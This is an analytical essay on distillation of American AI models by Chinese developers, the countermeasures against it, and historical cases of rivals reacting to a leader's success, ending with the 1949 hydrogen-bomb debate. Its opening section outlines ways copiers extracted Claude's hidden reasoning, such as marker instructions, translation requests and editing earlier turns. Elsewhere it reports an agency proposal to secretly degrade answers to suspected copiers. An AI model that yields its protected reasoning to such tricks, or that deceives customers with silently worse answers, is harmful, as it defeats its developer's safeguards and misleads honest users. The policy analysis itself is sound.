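Copiers usually gain most from the reasoning that precedes an answer, because their model can learn from it how to reach a result as well as what the result is. American developers hide most of this reasoning, so copiers try to make the model write it out again. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways of doing this. In each request, Alibaba included a fixed instruction that made Anthropic's model Claude write its reasoning between text markers. Another developer asked Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into other languages. A third tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, and then made large-scale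 use of the few that had worked.

Copiers also use the stronger model to help develop their own. They have had Claude grade their models' answers, write training exercises with solutions and clean up data. Alibaba also used it for research on model design. If a company sells a new model but makes its own researchers wait 60 or 90 days to use it, a rival that buys access can use it for research first.

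### How much a copier gains

Early attempts to copy a model by training on its answers gained little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on up to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's style, and human judges rated their answers about as highly as ChatGPT's, but the models hardly improved on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics.

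Copying the reasoning works much better. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a medium-sized model from Alibaba on about 800,000 worked answers, most of them from DeepSeek's own R1. The Alibaba model then scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition for American high-school students. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, it scored 47 percent.

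The Chinese journalist 许 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model Anthropic trained on Claude's full hidden reasoning solved 80.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while a model trained only on summaries of that reasoning solved 71.8 percent. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a copy weaker, but a model trained on summaries still does well.

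The AI researcher Nathan Lambert considers distillation useful but not decisive. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he estimated that the two heaviest users in Anthropic's first round of accusations had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is enough to matter, since his own team had used 20 billion for the comparable stage of training its model Olmo 3. But he thought the benefit would be hard to translate into months of lead. Training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

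### What a copier cannot get

A copier does not receive the stronger model's weights or see the probabilities it gives to each possible next word, which the original form of distillation relied on. The copier still has to train a capable model first. Lambert's main point is that in large-scale reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, so a developer cannot replace them with Claude's. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and the copier has to supply it.

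A copier cannot distill a model it can't reach. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it did not sell to the public. When a model is distilled, the leader's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the collected answers concern those subjects. For a cautious leader, the spread of these abilities without the safety work can be worse than losing time.

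### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

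In June, Anthropic told American lawmakers that people affiliated with Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's September report gave higher figures for different periods.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
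| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying recorded conversations with Claude, and accused MiniMax of using a shell company to run a service that resold access to American models.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer learned, because many were not training material. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up data it had already collected. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as those of its own Kimi model. Anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service in that period may have been testing Claude, though running the published weights would have avoided this.

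Other American companies made similar charges. OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on September 30 (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. SCSP, a Washington think tank that favours an American lead, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that nobody has independently checked the figures from Anthropic's earlier disclosures.

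### How China and the US government responded

None of the Chinese companies that American intelligence agencies named in September answered requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the charges an attack on China's AI development, and China's Ministry of Commerce called them "groundless and legally unsound," as quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

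Tian Feng gave the fullest defence in the state-run Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He said that developers everywhere use distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Distillation is a standard technique, as he says, and American developers regularly use it on their own models, but Anthropic's complaint is about false identities, stolen payment cards and a breach of its terms.

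Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported an April warning from the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that the campaigns let foreign developers appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026). When *How to catch a distilled model* appeared earlier in the year, no American law specifically prohibited distillation, and companies relied on their terms of service. By May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against distillation attacks.

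On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of campaigns to copy American AI models, dating back to late 2024. They named the models each company had targeted and said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) criticized one of their recommendations, that American companies secretly give suspected copiers slightly worse answers. Honest customers under suspicion would also get worse answers without knowing it. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

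### How well the countermeasures work

Banning accounts was not enough, because Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group of accounts after losing nearly 5,000. Anthropic now also tries to make each answer less useful to a copier. Claude shows only summaries of its reasoning, and software looks for requests meant to extract the full reasoning. On Anthropic's newer models, customers with new accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation, which is a common way to trick Claude into repeating its reasoning. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this rule applies to every API account.

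In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that these measures had reduced the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. A 90 percent cut would leave 15 million of the exchanges attributed to Alibaba, about as many as the February accusations attributed to all three developers together. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 million, which would hurt a copier much more.

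The measures also cost money. Anthropic says it turned away customers who would have bought trillions of tokens, as 许 reported, so a company that cares less about copying has a reason not to adopt them, and copiers can use its models instead. Zhipu gave up trying to learn hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. Martindale adds that companies have little defence against third parties selling recorded conversations. Anthropic's figures cover only what copiers took from Anthropic.

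### A copying rival slows down with the leader

Leakage makes a lead harder to keep, but it can also make a slowdown safer, because a rival that relies on copying slows down too. *America First* makes this argument about distillation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project extends it to theft, because a slowdown would also leave Chinese developers with weaker American models and methods to steal.

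Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and works at half speed for a year, making six months of normal progress. A rival that does all its own research at full speed makes twelve. The lead shrinks to 9 + 6 − 12 = 3 months of normal progress.

Now suppose the rival does no research of its own and has a copying lag of nine months, meaning it needs that long to reproduce whatever the leader has shown. At the end of the year, the rival has reached the level the leader had after three months. It is still nine calendar months behind, but the leader was working at half speed during those months, so the lead is 4.5 months of normal progress.

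The difference grows if the slowdown continues. The table gives the lead in months of normal progress.

| Months since the slowdown began | Independent rival | Pure copier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 18 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 24 | Rival 3 ahead | 4.5 |

For the first nine months the two rivals do equally well, because the copier is still copying work the leader did before it slowed down. A leader that slows down to find out which kind of rival it has may therefore have to wait the whole copying lag to learn the answer.

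Real rivals do some of both. In a simple model, a rival's own research moves it at a fraction o of normal speed, and it gets the rest from copying, in proportion to how far behind it is. If the leader stops completely, a rival L months behind catches up after

L × ln(1/o) / (1 − o) months.

The AI Futures Project expects China to need about a year to close a lead of four to eight months. If the leader stops with a six-month lead, this estimate fits a rival whose own research supplies about a fifth of its speed. The share would be about 6 percent for a four-month lead and 42 percent for an eight-month lead. If the leader only slows down, the rival in this model never catches up as long as the leader works faster than the rival could on its own. For example, if a leader nine months ahead slows to half speed and the rival's own research supplies a fifth of its speed, the lead settles at about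 3.4 months.

A rival's dependence on copying also limits what a leader gains by hurrying. A rival that only copies stays nine calendar months behind however fast the leader goes. If the rival can steal weights, the lead may be even shorter. The AI Futures Project warns that China could obtain superhuman AI right after American companies build it, and suggests that the United States might be further ahead at that point if it slowed capabilities research and rapidly improved security than if it raced.

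A slowdown by the leader also slows rivals that copy from it, but this effect weakens if the leader successfully restricts copying. Amodei's plan combines a slowdown with measures against distillation. If those measures work, Chinese developers lose a source of progress and the lead should grow. But more of their remaining progress would then be their own, so an American slowdown would do less to hold them back. Losing access also gives a rival more reason to invest in its own research.

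### What kind of rival the Chinese developers are

The American agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. The companies' behaviour supports part of this claim. They paid for a very large number of requests, kept replacing banned accounts and, in MiniMax's case, switched to a new American model within a day. *America First* suggests measuring what share of each foreign model's ability comes from American ones.

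The timing fits the agencies' description less well. SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index shows the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025. The agencies trace the campaigns back only to late 2024, so most of the narrowing probably happened before they began. By November 2025, after a year of alleged copying, the gap had grown to about 9 points. Distillation may have kept it from growing further, but these figures can't show whether it did.

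Chinese developers also have abilities that don't come from distillation. Lambert thinks, based on their published work, that they are excellent at running large-scale reinforcement learning, and SCSP credits them with real engineering advances. They probably rely on the leader for a good deal of their final training and much less for the rest. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow them somewhat, but they might not stop when the Americans did.

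Anthropic's countermeasures may provide better evidence during 2027. If other American companies adopt similar ones, Chinese developers will have much less reasoning from American models to train on. If their later models fall clearly further behind, copying was a large part of how they had kept up. If the gap stays at four to eight months, they are mostly independent, and each month that a slowdown delayed American models would use up nearly a month of the lead. Tighter chip controls would make the result harder to interpret, because they would also slow Chinese developers.

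## How a leader's visible success speeds up its rivals

Even a rival that can't distill the leader's model or spy on the leader gains something when the leader shows what it has built. The rival learns that such a system can be built, and often which method worked. Its government or investors become more willing to fund it, and skilled people become more willing to join. In most of the cases below, the rival had already started, so only part of what it did next was a response to the leader's success.

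### Proof that it can be done

The Soviet Union was working on uranium long before Hiroshima. In September 1942 the State Committee of Defence (1942) told the Academy of Sciences to resume its research and to report by the following April on whether a uranium bomb was possible. Progress was slow. By February 1943 the Academy had a nuclear laboratory in Kazan, but one installation for separating uranium, due on January 1, existed only as a draft (Council of the People's Commissars of USSR, *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc*, 1943).

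The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. On August 20, Stalin signed an order of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put Beria at the head of a Special Committee with authority over all atomic work. The minister for munitions gave up his post to run a new directorate that would build the atomic industry. The order set no limit on spending. The Special Committee decided the directorate's budget and workforce, the State Bank paid for construction, and outsiders needed special permission even to ask about the work. Beria also took charge of all atomic spying.

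The Soviet Union already had Fuchs's description of the bomb, but Beria had suspected that some of the spies' material was disinformation, and no document could prove that the design would explode. Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb worked, and the Soviet government made its small project a national priority. Some of the expansion would have come anyway, because the war with Germany had ended in May and a decree that month had already ordered more uranium mining.

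### Which route works

On August 12, 1945, the US government published an official account of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. It left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and weapon design. But it told readers which ways of making bomb material the Americans had carried through to full scale, so a rival could spend less time on the others. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed by the account, although the Americans persuaded him to accept it. A railway publishing house in Moscow released a Russian translation, Smyth's *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* (1946). The translators had compared American editions and noticed the differences. Leslie Groves, the project's director, had removed a sentence about a problem that affects production reactors from one edition, so a careful reader of both could see that he thought the problem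 mattered.

The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (June 1946) called for copies of both proven American designs, the plutonium bomb that Fuchs had described and the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

A leader can also show its rivals what to build by building it first. HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy completed in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships had four, and its turbines made it about three knots faster. It made older battleships look obsolete, and because Britain had far more of those than Germany, the new ship wiped out much of Britain's lead.

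Germany responded by spending more. Its new battleship *Nassau*, begun in July 1907, cost about 37 million marks, against about 24 million for its predecessors. Annual naval spending rose from roughly 230 million marks in 1905 to about 400 million in 1909. But the race had begun before *Dreadnought*. The German naval laws of 1898 and 1900 already provided for a fleet of 38 battleships, and the amendments of 1906 and 1908 enlarged and accelerated that plan. The idea behind the design was also known outside Britain. An Italian engineer had proposed a similar ship in 1903, and the US Congress had approved two in 1905, so defenders of Britain's decision to build *Dreadnought* could say that another country would soon have built one.

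Britain also tried restraint during these years. In 1906 a new government cut that year's building programme from four large ships to three. It then offered to drop one ship from the next year's programme if the peace conference at The Hague agreed to limit armaments. Germany refused to discuss limits, and its 1908 amendment raised its own rate to four large ships a year. In 1909 Britain ordered eight. Britain had slowed its building when its new design was already available for others to copy, and this did not slow Germany.

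### Money and political will

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. The United States had announced its own satellite plan more than two years earlier, and an army rocket team had asked for permission to launch one but didn't get it. The team got permission in November and launched a satellite on January 31, 1958.

The larger effect was on budgets. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) with an initial $520 million. In October the space agency NASA opened, with about 8,000 staff from an older aeronautics agency and $100 million a year. Congress had repeatedly rejected federal aid to schools, but in September it passed the National Defense Education Act, worth about $1 billion over four years, which paid for student loans and 5,500 graduate fellowships. Supporters of school funding had wanted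 much of this for years, and they got the votes because of Sputnik.

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, less than four months before the United States launched its own. That short lead pushed a rival with a much larger economy to move faster. After the Soviet Union also put the first person into space in 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to landing on the Moon, and NASA's budget passed $5 billion by 1965.

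Companies behave in much the same way. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto competing products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on March 21, 2023, and a month later announced the merger of its two main AI laboratories. Google had already built a chatbot and held it back, so it learned little about the technology from ChatGPT, but it became willing to accept more risk. The roles reversed in December 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI put off other products to improve ChatGPT, and released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

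### Talent

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that began in China. About 280 million people in China watched. AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and in July the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by the same year and called for universities to teach AI as its own subject. The education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate AI degrees in 2019 and another 180 a year later.

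It is hard to say how much of this AlphaGo caused. China had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, probably too soon after the Seoul match to have been influenced much by it, and its internet companies were already hiring AI researchers. American government reports on AI in late 2016 also drew attention in Beijing. AlphaGo did make AI famous, which matters when students choose a degree.

Not all the money that follows a famous success turns into progress. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years.

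### The Chinese response to Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it publicized the model's hacking skills but limited access to Project Glasswing, a group of mostly American companies.

The clearest response came from DeepSeek, which had relied on the wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and never taken outside money. Ten days after the announcement, The Information reported that DeepSeek was looking for investors. In April the reported target was at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The deal closed in June, raising about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion), and China's state AI fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights.

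Three people familiar with Liang's thinking said that Mythos had changed his mind, according to The Information's *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek* (2026). The Next Web's *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (2026) explains that he had concluded that matching Mythos would take far more money for data and compute. Liu's *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (2026) quotes an industry insider who gave another reason at the time, which was that DeepSeek needed a market price for its employees' stock options to stop them leaving. Both reasons can be true. DeepSeek may well have planned to raise a few hundred million dollars before Mythos. The deal's later growth to more than twenty times that size fits the Mythos account better, though eager investors could also explain it.

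DeepSeek soon sought at least 10 billion yuan more, partly for computing capacity. It suspended that round in July, partly because Liang was annoyed that remarks attributed to him had spread online, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026), ByteDance was training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3 and close to the size of Mythos. A company as rich as ByteDance might have built it even without seeing Mythos succeed. Zhipu's co-founder Jie Tang predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos before the end of the year.

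Interest in self-improving AI predates Mythos. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads AI development at Xiaomi, told officials and investors in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year.

By August, Chinese officials feared that Mythos could be used as a weapon, resented that China could not use it even for ordinary purposes, and were drafting sanctions in case Washington acted first, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber a serious risk to Chinese infrastructure but gave no example of an attack, according to Stan (2026) in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*.

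Some of this resentment came from being shut out. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates an analysis by the China office of the consulting firm IDC, which complained that Glasswing's members could repair their software with the model's help while Chinese companies, using much of the same software, had to find the flaws on their own. In June American officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that days later Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with the message that frontier intelligence "should not belong to only a few people." A leader could have frightened its rivals less by including some of their cyber defenders.

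Fear of the leader can also keep people working for its rivals. In September a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote that AI would soon do his job as well as he did. He kept working because other companies would carry on without him and because he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) found that online comments overwhelmingly supported him. Liu is one engineer, but American companies make the same argument about China.

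### When a visible lead makes a rival give up

Sometimes a rival gives up. After American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, the Soviet Union turned to space stations, launched the first one in 1971, and claimed it had never been in a race to the Moon. Its Moon rocket also failed in all four launches, so the American success was only part of the reason it gave up.

Germany eventually gave way at sea too. *Dreadnought* had encouraged it to compete, but Britain discouraged it over several years by continuing to order more ships than Germany did. In February 1913 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, said he could accept ten battleships to Britain's sixteen. By then the German army had priority for new money.

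A company can leave the race more easily than a government can, because it can use the winner's product. In early 2025, 01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training very large models and built its products on DeepSeek's open models instead.

Chinese developers as a whole put much of their effort into efficiency, adoption and robots, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Brookings attributes this to limited resources and government policy, and ByteDance and DeepSeek are still trying to match the best American models, so the pattern doesn't show that a rival has changed course.

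These rivals gave up when the prize was gone, when catching up was hopelessly expensive, or when they could share in the winner's success. Beijing does not yet see AI in any of these ways. China has a large economy and believes its security is at stake, and American policy is to deny it the best models.

### Slowing down in public

A demonstration that speeds up the rival shortens the time a lead can buy. Suppose the leader works at a fraction s of normal speed and its success makes the rival faster by a fraction g. A lead of L months then lasts

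L / (1 + g − s) months.

If a leader's visible success makes its rival 25 percent faster, a six-month lead allows a full stop of 4.8 months instead of 6. If the leader works at half speed, the lead lasts 8 months instead of 12, and at three quarters speed it lasts 12 months instead of 24. The 25 percent is invented, since nobody has measured this effect, but any speedup shortens a partial slowdown by a larger percentage than it shortens a full stop.

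The rival needs time to speed up. DeepSeek has to buy chips with its new money, and the first stage of training a model like ByteDance's typically takes three to six months, according to OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic's Mythos*. If a slowdown begins soon after the demonstration and lasts only a few months, it might end before the rival's extra effort produces anything, but a year-long slowdown would not.

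A leader that withholds a model can still speed up its rivals by describing it. A Chinese commentator translated by ChinaTalk saw Anthropic as telling the world what Mythos could do while withholding the model. Anthropic's restrictions protected Mythos from distillation, but Liang could decide that he needed more money without using it.

### Slowing down in secret

A leader could hide its results instead. Another Chinese writer quoted by ChinaTalk feared this, because once leading companies stopped offering their best models, companies that were behind could not distill those models or easily find out how they worked.

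Secrecy is a weaker defence than it looks, because rivals can detect it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the Allies were secretly working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project.

Secrecy also makes caution harder. Outside researchers cannot test a model they have not heard of, and the public cannot object to it. Rivals may imagine something worse than the truth. If both sides hide their models, neither can measure the lead it plans to spend on caution. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one contributor thought China could hide a frontier model more easily than it once hid weapons factories, since nobody has a confident estimate of how much AI compute China owns.

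Smyth faced the same choice in 1945. He wrote that citizens could decide national policy wisely only if they were informed, and his rules allowed him to publish what competent scientists already knew or could work out. An AI company could do something similar by giving evaluators and governments full access while telling the public about the dangers but not the methods. That would keep the methods secret, but the company could not warn people that a model can break into their computers without also telling its rivals that such a model is possible.

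### Whether a good example spreads as fast

Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leader's safe practices also spread, for example through hiring. Many recruits tell Anthropic that they chose it because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

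He offers no figures, and the account is his own. It is plausible for inexpensive practices that appeal to job applicants, such as publishing safety research. But a company that slows down loses revenue and perhaps its market position, and a competitor can praise the slowdown without joining in. Investors reward a more capable model immediately, so capabilities probably spread faster than restraint.

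There is some sign that Anthropic's example has reached China. One Chinese technology outlet defended the company's decision to keep Mythos from the public. In July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and his regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the strongest Chinese models. Two of the four contributors to a ChinaTalk discussion thought that China would most probably give its first Mythos-level model to ministries and large companies first, as Anthropic had done. But Zhipu and Moonshot had both released strong open-weight models since April, apparently without close official scrutiny.

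## The 1949 advice against building the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and set off a secret argument in Washington about how to respond. Most proposals were to expand work already under way, such as uranium mining and atomic bomb production. The exception was a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which officials called the Super. The government's scientific advisers opposed it, partly because they thought the country's existing advantage made restraint safe.

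An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start the fusion of light atoms, which releases far more energy. American physicists had worked on the theory since 1942, but the work had low priority and produced no practical result.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear weapons work, put the question to its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Eight of the nine members, including Harvard president James Conant and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, met on October 29 and 30.

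### What the committee recommended

The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted the United States to keep improving its weapons. It asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield. It also strongly supported the "booster" program, in which a little fusion fuel makes an atomic bomb more efficient, so American scientists would have kept learning about fusion.

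The Super of 1949 was a design for igniting deuterium, a cheap heavy form of hydrogen, with an atomic bomb. It would almost certainly also need some tritium, another form of hydrogen, which is easier to ignite but very expensive to make. Nobody could show that a design worked without building and exploding it. The committee still thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Designers could always add more deuterium, so the bomb's explosive power would be limited only by the size an aircraft or ship could carry.

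No member endorsed an all-out program, and they differed only over how firmly the United States should renounce the bomb. Six wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it, while Fermi and Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

### Morality, deterrence and technical doubt

Conant wrote the majority annex, the statement that the six signed. It called the Super a possible "weapon of genocide," because its only purpose would be to destroy a vast area at once, and concluded that nobody should ever produce one. The six doubted that the bomb would work or that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years. They thought that building an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. They also hoped that by not building the Super, the United States would set an example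 that helped to limit war.

The six opposed the bomb mainly on moral grounds. They thought it would probably work. If their main doubt had been about the physics, they could have asked for more research and left the decision open. Instead they wanted a permanent renunciation, which makes sense only if building the bomb would be wrong even if it worked.

The American stock of atomic bombs made it look safe to refuse the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. In 1949 the United States had about 170 atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had only just tested its first. So the committee proposed to rely on the American lead in atomic bombs and accept the risk of falling behind on the hydrogen bomb. Parrack's argument about AI has the same structure, since he thinks an American advantage in compute would protect the United States if it lost the lead in models.

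Fermi and Rabi put the moral case more strongly in their minority annex, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." They proposed that the president invite other countries to pledge not to build it. They argued that the pledge would not require inspectors, because a country could not finish the weapon without a test, and the United States could probably detect one. If a country broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

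The commissioners split three to two. *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) gave President Truman their views. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, agreed with the committee's majority and thought Americans already relied too much on atomic weapons. Henry Smyth, who wrote the 1945 account of the bomb project, argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He wanted an early review if new talks on international control failed.

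At least one person on each side wanted to make the Soviet Union an offer. Gordon Dean, one of the two who disagreed, suggested approaching Moscow first through secret diplomatic channels. If the Soviet Union refused to negotiate controls in good faith, the United States would publish the record and build the bomb.

### The case for building it

Lewis Strauss, the other commissioner in favour, feared that the Soviet Union would be the only country with the weapon if the United States gave it up. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) estimated that development might take about two years, so a Soviet program that had started some years earlier could be close to finishing. He did not think a government of atheists would hold back on moral grounds, or that the Kremlin would believe an American promise. He also thought a later decision to resume development might look like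 a threat if it came during a crisis.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), who headed the armed forces, told the Secretary of Defense that it "would be intolerable" if only the Soviet Union had the hydrogen bomb. They wanted at least to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and predicted that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it.

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, answered the scientists in a letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*. He thought they contradicted themselves. If the hydrogen bomb could do no more than existing bombs, there was no reason to single it out, and if it was a wholly new kind of weapon, it would be decisive in war. He calculated that one hydrogen bomb able to destroy 1,000 square miles would do the work of 143 atomic bombs.

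The two claims are compatible, because a bomb can be far more destructive than any target requires. The area that a blast destroys grows only with the two-thirds power of the energy released. A thousand times the energy destroys

1000^(2/3) = 100

times the area, which is the top of the committee's range. Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, as McMahon acknowledged, and few other Soviet cities were large enough to need a Super.

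His argument about a surprise attack was harder to answer. An attacker with half a dozen Supers could use them on the main industrial areas and save hundreds of atomic bombs for the other side's airfields. The victim might then have few bombs left to retaliate with, so the American arsenal would offer less protection than the committee supposed. This argument holds only if the attacker has hundreds of atomic bombs, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1949 but might later acquire.

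McMahon also rejected a pledge without inspections. He doubted that distant instruments could identify a fusion explosion, and he saw little use in learning that the Soviet Union had nearly finished its bomb if the United States was too far behind to catch up.

The physicist Edward Teller was the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb among scientists. He and his allies argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, and that the United States would become a second-class power if it did not.

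### Truman's decision

The committee and most of the commissioners wanted to take the argument to the public, but the two sides could not. An essay in the New York Review of Books recounts that when a senator mentioned the bomb on television on November 1, almost nobody noticed. Detailed newspaper stories appeared only in January. They infuriated Truman, who pressed for a quick decision.

On January 31, 1950, Truman told Lilienthal to determine whether the bomb was technically feasible. According to the archive summary of Truman's letter, the commission and the Defense Department would decide together how large and how fast the program should be. In public, Truman said only that work would continue on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

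Truman's order to find out whether a hydrogen bomb would work was a compromise on paper, because it did not oblige anyone to produce one. His advisers had already raised the question of whether a feasibility program would prejudge the larger decisions, in a passage quoted in *NSC 68*, the strategy review he ordered the same day. The program did prejudge them. Six weeks later, after the news that Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union, Truman ordered an all-out program. A leader that takes only the first step towards a dangerous technology, and means to stop and think afterwards, may face the next decision before it has learned anything.

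### The bombs that followed

The design Truman had approved, known as the Super, did not work. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and an assistant calculated that it would need far more tritium than Teller had assumed, according to *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990), which draws on a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. Reactors that make one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Fermi then found that the burning deuterium would probably lose heat faster than it produced it, so the reaction would die out.

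Bethe thought these calculations could have been done before Truman decided, because the data already existed. He wrote that the committee's technical doubts were more justified than its members had imagined.

The technical doubts about the hydrogen bomb were justified for only about a year. In early 1951 Ulam realized that an atomic bomb could compress the fusion fuel before igniting it, and Teller proposed using the bomb's radiation to do this. In the resulting two-stage design, an atomic bomb sets off a separate fusion stage, which designers can make as large as they like.

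| Date | Country | Test | Energy released |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Mike, the first two-stage device, too heavy to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, the largest American bomb that used only fission | 0.5 megatons |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | First Soviet device with fusion fuel, in a single stage | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | Bravo, a two-stage device that could be adapted for aircraft | 15 megatons |
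| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet two-stage bomb | 1.6 megatons |

A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT, and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima released about 0.015 megatons.

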